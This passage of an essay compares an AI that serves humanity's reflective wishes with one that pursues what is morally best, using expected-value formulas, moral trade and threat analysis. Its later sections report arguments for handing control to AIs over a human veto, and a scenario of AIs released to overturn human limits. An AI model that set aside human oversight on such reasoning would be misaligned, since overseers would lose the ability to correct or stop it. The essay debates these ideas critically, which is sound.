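With *n* equal groups, each can achieve 1/*n* of the value alone, so a hybrid is worthwhile if its quality on every view exceeds 1/*n*. If there are 100 groups and the best hybrid has a quality of 0.05, each group gets five times what it could achieve alone but still forgoes 0.95 of the value. Views that look alike can be especially hard to combine. Two people who both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

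The result then depends on what share of the universe altruists with the correct view would control, compared with other people who have linear wants. Forethought roughly guesses that if one in *N* people is altruistic, altruists make up about 10 in *N* of those with linear wants. They are overrepresented because few people today care about anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic. But wealth and reflection could give many other people linear wants.

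If all altruists have linear wants, the guess implies that a tenth of humanity does. The other nine tenths could sell their distant galaxies to that tenth for little in return, which would multiply the altruists' share by ten. Altruists who were 1 percent of the population would then control about 10 percent of the universe. On a linear view, the human-use future would be worth about 0.1 plus any value in what the others did, assuming that all the altruists had the correct view.

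*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that trade matters only if some people, but not most, have the correct view and hold significant power, which it considers a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination. The range is wider than that suggests, since Forethought counts minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. But Forethought guesses that so small a minority would end up with only one part in 100,000 of the universe, so trade may well happen and still leave nearly all the value unrealized.

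### Goods that everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that works well even when everyone has linear wants. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with "consensium", meaning whatever everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to make consensium instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

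In general, *n* people gain from such an agreement if

*n* × *w* > *v*,

where *w* is the value each places on the shared good and *v* the value each places on a private one. The collector who cares 1 percent more about galaxies than about helping others gives nothing alone, but a single partner with the same wants is enough to change that. A very weak concern for others could therefore direct the whole surplus, as long as people can hold one another to the agreement.

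Forethought found it surprisingly hard to get people to fund a shared good together, because everyone would prefer that others pay. A contract that everyone must sign fails if one person refuses. If only 90 percent must sign, each person can hope to be among the 10 percent who don't. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best approach.

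A human-serving AI could do what the tax collector does without collecting anything, because it acts for everyone at once and nobody can hold back a galaxy. It could also consult people's wishes as they were before anyone had a reason to change them. But this depends on how it combines those wishes. It will find consensium if it looks for the plan that everyone prefers to the results of acting separately, but it will produce a million galaxies of copies if it gives each person a galaxy and carries out their instructions. If consensium is the best use of resources and the copies are nearly worthless, almost the entire loss comes from the method of combining wishes, since the wishes are the same in both cases.

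However, what people have in common may not be what is best. Humans might agree on creating minds like their own when other minds would flourish more, or on keeping space as a nature reserve. They might also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Someone who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as consensium will gain more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with ten billion humans. Some people also seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes regardless of how much good it does, so an agreement that made consensium cheaper wouldn't change how much they spent on it.

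### Who bargains, and when

Trade can't help the correct moral view if nobody with power holds it. OscarD points out that giving power to a few randomly chosen people doesn't lower the expected share of power held by people with the correct view, but makes that share much more variable. Suppose 1 percent of people have the correct view and trade multiplies their share tenfold. If everyone has equal power, the future is worth 0.1 on a linear view, ignoring anything good the others do. If one random person rules, the future has a 1 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 0.01. MacAskill agrees with this reasoning. OscarD adds that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which would make a dictatorship even worse.

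This is a reason for the human-serving AI to include everyone's wishes. If it extrapolated only its builders' wishes, it might leave out most of the potential trading partners, even if the builders were all kind people.

Including everyone creates a different danger, because a majority might ban whatever a minority values most. A hedonist could argue that laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs already forbid some of the best experiences available. Yudkowsky's preference for making outcomes easier to block than to bring about would increase the danger, since people who found hedonium disgusting could veto it even in galaxies they would never visit. Removing the veto would be risky, because it also protects against horrors. Limiting it to outcomes that wrong someone would keep much of that protection while leaving the minority free to use its galaxies as it wishes.

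The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some deals are possible only while people are uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. People today don't know what they would want on reflection, so they might agree to a fair division that they would later reject. They are also poor enough that a modest share would satisfy many of their wants. Once they are very rich, the wants that remain will mainly be insatiable ones, which are the hardest to reconcile.

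An AI that works out everyone's reflective wishes before dividing the universe would lose both advantages. It could instead apply the bargain that people would have made before those wishes were known, if their reflective selves would still respect it.

### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating vast numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. People with the correct moral view may be especially reluctant to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

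In an example from Forethought, people devote 1 percent of all resources to carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls by at most two percentage points, because 1 percent of the good is missing and the harm cancels another 1 percent. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction. Theories that count goods and bads separately and cap the value of the goods are also very vulnerable to threats. Forethought thinks if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on every type of view it considers except the linear ones.

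Moral limits should prevent the worst threats. Torturing animals or digital minds to extract concessions from somebody else is wrong on almost any view, so the human-serving AI could not do it, either for itself or for Alice. Everyone would know this, so nobody would believe such a threat from the AI. Maximising utilitarianism is a possible exception, because it permits a threat whenever making it has the best results.

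Threats might still influence the AI indirectly. To combine people's wishes, it might estimate what they would agree to, which depends on what each could do if negotiations failed. If it assumed that Alice would then mistreat animals, Bob would have to make concessions even though Alice had never threatened to do so. The AI's designers could avoid this by having it assume that nobody harms anyone when negotiations fail.

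People can also threaten to withhold something good. For example, a majority could threaten to leave the distant galaxies empty unless the utilitarians give up nearly everything they own. If leaving the galaxies empty is morally permissible, the AI may be free to carry out this threat. Forethought worries less about such threats because threatening harm usually gives more leverage for the same sacrifice. But threats to withhold good are the main kind left once the AI refuses to do wrong. On a linear view, carrying one out could lose almost all the value of the future, though it would not make the future worse than extinction.

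The AI's moral limits apply only to that AI, and a rival superintelligence could threaten it. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, OscarD worries about war and threats if competing powers expand into space, and proposes that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence aligned to "the good". This superintelligence would be much like an AI that does what is morally best, and both countries might accept it because neither knows which of them would otherwise win.

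### MacAskill's estimates

MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, was below 1 percent in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Some of the arguments about convergence and trade brought it close to 10 percent, and more careful study then lowered it slightly, to the present 5 to 10 percent. In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse call it a big caveat that the optimism about trade sets aside the risk of futures with astronomical amounts of suffering.

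The estimate is for society in general, so it doesn't directly apply to the human-serving AI. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* defines survival as avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment. After that, a dictator might still take over, competition might lead to a future nobody chose, or false ideas might become too widespread to correct. A human-serving AI that worked as intended and included everyone would prevent much of this, so its expected value could be well above 10 percent. But MacAskill's average presumably includes some futures in which people deliberately aim for the best outcome, perhaps with an optimising AI. Those futures raise the average but aren't evidence that a human-serving AI would do well.

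The expected value may not describe any likely future. It would be about 7 percent of the ideal if there were a 7 percent chance that people converge on the truth and create a nearly ideal future, and every other future were worth almost nothing. But no possible future would be worth close to 7 percent.

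## Estimating the loss when the moral theory is unknown and either AI may miss its aim

Whoever chooses between the two AIs won't know which moral theory is true or whether either AI will work as intended. Averaging the loss over the possibilities can account for both uncertainties. But averaging over moral theories also requires a judgement about how much is at stake under each one, and that judgement can change the estimate more than the probabilities do.

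### Averaging across theories

*No Easy Eutopia*, the Forethought essay that supplied the scale from 0 to 1, gives an example with three versions of utilitarianism, each with a one-in-three chance of being true. The first is linear and sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The second sets an upper and a lower limit. The third has the same upper limit but no lower limit.

| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
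|---|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The common-sense utopia has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.533, so the value forgone is 0.467. A guarantee of that utopia is then as good as a gamble with a 53.3 percent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. This is far from the break-even chance on any single view, which is 0.01 percent on the linear view and 80 percent on the other two.

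Because each column runs from 0 to 1, the average treats the step from extinction to the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. Forethought calls this choice arbitrary. Multiplying every number in a column by ten leaves that view's ranking of gambles unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the average. The average therefore depends on how the three views' units compare, which we don't know.

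The exchange rates can go into the formula explicitly. Let *c*ᵢ be the probability of theory *i*, *v*ᵢ the value of the human-serving AI's future on that theory, and *k*ᵢ the importance, in some common unit, of getting from extinction to the best feasible future. Then

value forgone = Σ *c*ᵢ*k*ᵢ(1 − *v*ᵢ) / Σ *c*ᵢ*k*ᵢ.

If the human-use future is worth 0.1 on a linear view and 1 on a view with a low ceiling, the loss depends on the two inputs as follows.

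| Probability of the linear view | Loss if both views have equal stakes | Loss if the linear view has 10,000 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.89 |

Someone who is 99 percent sure of the ceiling view could therefore put the loss at less than 1 percent or at almost 90 percent. More confidence in the ceiling view won't bring these estimates much closer together if the stakes on the linear view are much higher.

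### How to set a common scale

Forethought compares two options to show how much the scale matters. The safety-focused option has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. In the calculation, the near-best future counts as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst.

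On the same scale, the safety-focused option scores 0.53 and the upside-focused option scores about −333, which is far worse than extinction. The negative score comes from the third view, where a tenth of −10,000 is −1,000, and the values in the other two columns are too small to offset it.

Variance normalisation rescales each view so that value varies equally widely on all of them. It requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible future before any option is chosen. An illustrative prior gives the best feasible future 10 percent, common-sense utopia 60 percent, extinction 29.5 percent and the worst future 0.5 percent. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are, is then 0.31 on the linear view, 0.40 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 705 on the view with only a ceiling. Dividing each view's values by its standard deviation shrinks the negative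 value that the third view assigns to the worst future to about the size of the positive values that the other views assign to good futures. The safety-focused option then scores 0.70 and the upside-focused option 0.68.

The pairwise method connects two views through something they plausibly agree on. The linear view and the ceiling-only view both count bad things without limit, so they should agree about how bad the worst future is. This requires multiplying the linear column by 10,000. The two ceiling views agree about every choice between futures better than extinction, so their columns can stay as they are. The best feasible future is now worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the other two, while common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other two. With these numbers, the three views nearly agree about the value of a happy civilisation around one star but disagree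 about how much the rest of the universe could add.

| What the views are assumed to share | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| The distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The variance of value, with the prior above | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 |

Each row has its own unit, so scores can be compared only within a row. Forethought used its own inputs and ranks the options in the same order for the first, third and fourth rows. It reports the safety-focused option far ahead in the first, narrowly ahead in the third and far behind in the fourth.

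A small change in the prior could reverse the order of the two nearly tied options in the third row. If the prior gives the worst future a probability of 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and extinction 29 percent, the upside-focused option leads by 0.78 to 0.68. Making dystopias more likely in the prior makes this option look better, which seems backwards. This happens because the third view's values become more spread out, so the method shrinks them further.

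Forethought rejects the first two rows because they tie the scale to the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times more valuable. Keeping that value fixed at 1 would have meant shrinking every other value on the linear view to match, including the value of helping people on Earth. The linear view would then have lost nearly all its influence over everyday choices because of a discovery about galaxies, which would be absurd. Variance normalisation avoids this only if the prior stays fixed when astronomers learn something new.

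Both methods that Forethought finds more plausible give the linear view the highest stakes in choices among futures better than extinction. If that is right, moral uncertainty is less reassuring than it seems from the figure of 0.533, and the loss in the human-use future is closer to 0.9 than to 0.45. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives a reason for doubt. A supporter of the linear view who didn't yet know what the world was like would give up influence in a world like ours to gain it in worlds where far more value is possible, perhaps an infinite amount. I don't think anybody knows how much weight to give to such a hypothetical bargain between supporters of different moral theories, and Forethought draws no strong conclusions about which scale is correct.

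### When either AI may fail

So far, both AIs have done what their designers intended. Let *h* be the probability that the human-serving AI works, *v* the value of the future it then brings about, and *o* the probability that the optimising AI reaches the best feasible future. If any failure is worth 0, the same as extinction, the optimising AI has the higher expected value when

*o* > *h* × *v*.

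Suppose *h* is 0.9. If the human-serving AI's future is worth 0.1, the optimising AI needs better than a 9 percent chance of reaching the best future. If it is worth 0.8, the chance must be better than 72 percent. These inputs are made up, and nobody can reliably measure any of them. But in this example, on expected value alone, a designer who thinks the loss is 0.9 should prefer an optimising AI with a 10 percent chance of success to a human-serving AI with a 90 percent chance.

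The break-even chance also depends on the choice of a common scale. With even odds on the linear and ceiling views, the human-use future averages 0.55 if the stakes are equal, and the break-even chance is 49.5 percent. If the linear view has 10,000 times the stakes, the average falls to about 0.1 and the break-even chance to 9 percent.

An optimising AI that is competent and not hostile can still miss its target by pursuing a slightly wrong morality. For example, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if the total view is true, the world that a critical-level theory ranks highest might be worth about 1 percent as much as the best one. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how such errors could arise. People learn concepts from familiar cases, and the further they extend a concept beyond those cases, the less clear it is how the concept applies. An AI deciding what to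 do with a galaxy would have to extend "good" far beyond familiar cases.

The human-serving AI has to extend concepts too. It must work out what billions of people would want after more reflection than any of them has done, and what is permissible in situations that no human moral code covers, such as merging two digital minds. A mistake about permissibility could be as serious as a mistake about value, so the fragility argument counts against both designs.

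Some of the risk is common to both and cancels out. Let *a* be the chance that training gives an AI the goal its designers intended, whichever goal that is, and *b* the chance that an AI trying to do what is best finds out what that is. Suppose the human-serving AI has no further difficulties. Then *h* = *a* and *o* = *ab*, and the optimising AI is better when

*b* > *v*.

On these assumptions, progress in making AIs pursue the intended goal doesn't favour either design. The choice depends on whether the probability *b* that an AI discovers the true morality is greater than the goodness of people's wishes, rated from 0 to 1. Any doubt about whether the AI can work out people's wishes further lowers the value *b* must exceed.

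*b* is very hard to estimate. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a decent chance that people will eventually build AIs that can answer every difficult ethical question. In a podcast summarised by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that AIs could improve their own philosophy by repeatedly evaluating it. The two also discussed whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy. One test they considered was to train AIs with different standards for weighing evidence and see whether they reached the same moral conclusions. Agreement would be encouraging, but AIs trained on the same human writing could share its mistakes.

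Grace objects that a near miss may still produce something wonderful, which would strengthen the case for the optimising AI. If every failure were a near miss worth 0.05, the 9 percent threshold would fall to about 4 percent. If near misses were worth more than 0.09, the optimising AI would be the better choice even if it could never hit the target exactly. But the same leniency would have to apply to human wishes that are slightly off, which would also raise the value of the AI that serves humanity.

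Bentham's Bulldog has roughly estimated *v*, though for somewhat different futures. He guesses that a world built on a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10 percent of the best one, and that a world nobody steers would be worth less than 10 percent of the compromise. The human-serving AI is closer to the compromise than to the unsteered world. In fact, if there are no moral facts, he wants AIs to act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold on ideal reflection. For example, if half of people would accept the total view, that view would have half the votes. Setting *v* at 10 percent again gives a break-even chance of 9 percent.

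However, Forethought's summary of the podcast also reports that he expects "do what's objectively good" and "do what humans would want on reflection" to converge eventually. If they do, *v* is close to 1, and the optimising AI has to be about as reliable as the human-serving one to match it, so there would be little reason to take extra risk for it. The case for taking that risk is strongest if reflection leaves people far from the moral truth but an AI can still find it.

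### Failures worse than extinction

Setting every failure at 0 flatters the riskier AI. Suppose instead that a failure of either design is worth −*L* on average. The optimising AI is then better when

*o* > *h* × (*v* + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

| Average value of a failure | Chance needed if the human-serving AI yields 0.1 | Chance needed if it yields 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 72% |
| −0.1 | 16% | 74% |
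| −1 | 49.5% | 81% |
| −10 | 83% | 88% |
| −10,000 | Almost 90% | Almost 90% |

As failures get worse, both columns approach 90 percent, the human-serving AI's chance of success. The better AI is then the one less likely to fail, almost regardless of how much value would be lost by following people's wishes.

*L* can be large even if terrible futures are rare. If 99 percent of failures are worth 0 and 1 percent are 100 times as bad as the best future is good, *L* is 1, and the threshold in the first column rises from 9 to 49.5 percent. On the ceiling-only view in Forethought's example, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, so *L* would also be 1 if one failure in 10,000 ended that way and the rest were worth 0.

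The two designs may also fail in different ways. An AI that aims to fill the universe with flourishing minds, but is wrong about what flourishing is, might fill it with suffering minds instead, which would be far worse than a universe of paperclips. If only the optimising AI's failures have negative value, averaging −1, it needs a 54.5 percent chance of success to match the human-serving AI's expected value. If they average −10, it needs 92 percent, which is more than the human-serving AI's 90. But a human-serving AI that fails might also create vast numbers of minds, perhaps as servants, so it isn't obvious which design's failures are worse.

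Negative values can favour the optimising AI too. On a critical-level view with a high threshold, the human-use future can be worth −0.125 even if the human-serving AI works perfectly. If failures are worth 0, even an optimising AI that is certain to fail is then the better choice. Few people would act on that conclusion, and it is a reason to be wary of basing such a decision on one theory's numbers alone.

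### The dispute over gambling with survival

If the break-even chance is 9 percent, following the expected-value rule can mean accepting a 90 percent risk that everyone dies. In 2026, writers on AI publicly debated whether anyone should think this way and whether people at AI companies already do.

In June, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, and because people would probably ignore moral advice they found strange. He compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The chess example favours his case because everybody can see who wins. A veto over a superintelligence would lose value whenever the AI was right and people were wrong, but it would prevent disaster if the AI's values were wrong and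 someone noticed.

Dan Hendrycks replied in September in *Suicidal Compassion*, his AI Frontiers essay recommending Eigenism. He accepts that many utilitarians at AI companies would like humans to keep a share of the future, as in the proposal to give them 0.01 percent of all resources, but he argues that nobody can control outcomes precisely enough to guarantee that share. Designers may have to choose between protecting human survival and preserving the chance of an enormous amount of well-being among AIs, and some utilitarians might then consider human extinction a risk worth taking.

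The break-even formula can show how much this matters. Suppose everyone's death counts as a loss of *D*, in addition to any lost value, and every failure of either AI kills everyone. Let *q* be the chance that an optimising AI that succeeds also leaves people alive with their share. It is then the better choice when

*o* > *h* × (*v* + *D*) / (1 + *qD*).

With *h* at 0.9, *v* at 0.1 and *D* at 1, the optimising AI needs a 49.5 percent chance of success if people are certain to get their share, 66 percent if they have an even chance of it, and 99 percent if they are certain to die. So anyone who gives human survival great weight of its own should care a lot about how precisely designers can control the outcome. On the linear view alone, *D* is 0, so *q* drops out of the formula, and the reserved galaxy is worth at most one part in 20 billion. This is good evidence for the essay's claim that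 a utilitarian calculation gives people very little protection when the division is uncertain.

*Suicidal Compassion* is less fair to Bentham's Bulldog himself. It quotes his view that reflective AIs are more likely to get moral questions right, but leaves out his conditions. Before handing control to AIs, he wants strong evidence that they aren't scheming. He also wants them to have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, remain willing to revise their values, and have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for people to take back control. Writing for 80,000 Hours in July, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) called misaligned AI "certainly a serious risk."

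Those conditions amount to raising *o* before choosing, and on a linear view there is plenty of time for that. If each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, a century of testing loses one part in 50 million. The testing would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even a thousandth of a percentage point. A patient utilitarian therefore has no reason to accept a 9 percent chance today if waiting could improve it.

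But Bentham's Bulldog allows that waiting may not always be possible. He says people shouldn't hand over control until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse." Someone who believed that human control would forgo 99 percent of the value could think the alternative was worse almost from the start. He also says his arguments give some reason to worry about short-term measures to prevent a handover, because such measures make it less likely that one will ever happen. *Suicidal Compassion* imagines voters deciding to limit the power of AIs, and utilitarians at a company releasing AIs that could overturn the decision. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose this. He favours deals, political rights for digital minds and tight rules on who may build powerful AIs. But his argument from expected value doesn't rule out such a release, so he would need another reason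 to oppose it.

Readers of the essay replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a thread on the EA Forum, the main effective altruism discussion site. One commenter pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no well-being, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future. Another wrote that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't maximise anyone's well-being, so people who want blissful AIs still have to solve alignment first. Both replies are right about careless gambles, in which *o* is tiny. Neither addresses what a utilitarian should do if *o* is 50 percent and everyone dies otherwise, which is the kind of gamble that is the essay's concern.

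The first commenter also objected that the essay treats impartiality as mistaken because its conclusions are unwelcome, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked impartial conclusions too. This is a fair reply to an argument from unpopularity, but it is less effective against the claim that a small group may not gamble with everyone's lives, because the people AI puts at risk have a right not to be killed, while slave owners had no right to the people they held.

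That claim doesn't depend on the odds. A pension fund's trustee may not stake the whole fund on one bet without the members' agreement, even if the odds are favourable. Someone can therefore believe that the human-serving AI gives up 90% of the value and still think it would be wrong to risk human lives to recover it. A footnote in Forethought's essay points out that even a supporter of the linear view can accept a ban on extreme gambles. Maximising utilitarians can accept such a ban only as a useful rule of thumb. The essay's real target is the combination of a linear view with the belief that people must always do whatever has the best expected results.

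Smith (2026), an economist, argues in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* that how much risk of extinction to accept for a chance at utopia depends on how highly people value survival, and that utilitarianism has no agreed way to set that value. It could assign death a value of zero, because nothing matters to the dead, or treat it as infinitely bad, because many people would do anything to avoid it. If death is infinitely bad, *D* is infinite, and no amount of value in distant galaxies can justify the slightest increase in the risk. But few people live as if death were infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of dying when they drive to the shops.

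Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accused effective altruists of being too open to handing the future to AI, and called on humanists to take the lead. But building the human-serving AI would also hand the future to AI, since it would decide what people want on reflection, and what morality lets them have, without waiting for anyone to agree. In the break-even example it has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and in the version where failure means death, its builders are taking that risk with eight billion lives. If it is wrong for a few people to gamble with human survival, it is also wrong for them to build this AI without wider consent. They would probably get that consent more easily than the builders of an AI that does what is morally best, because the people at risk would also be the ones who stood to gain.
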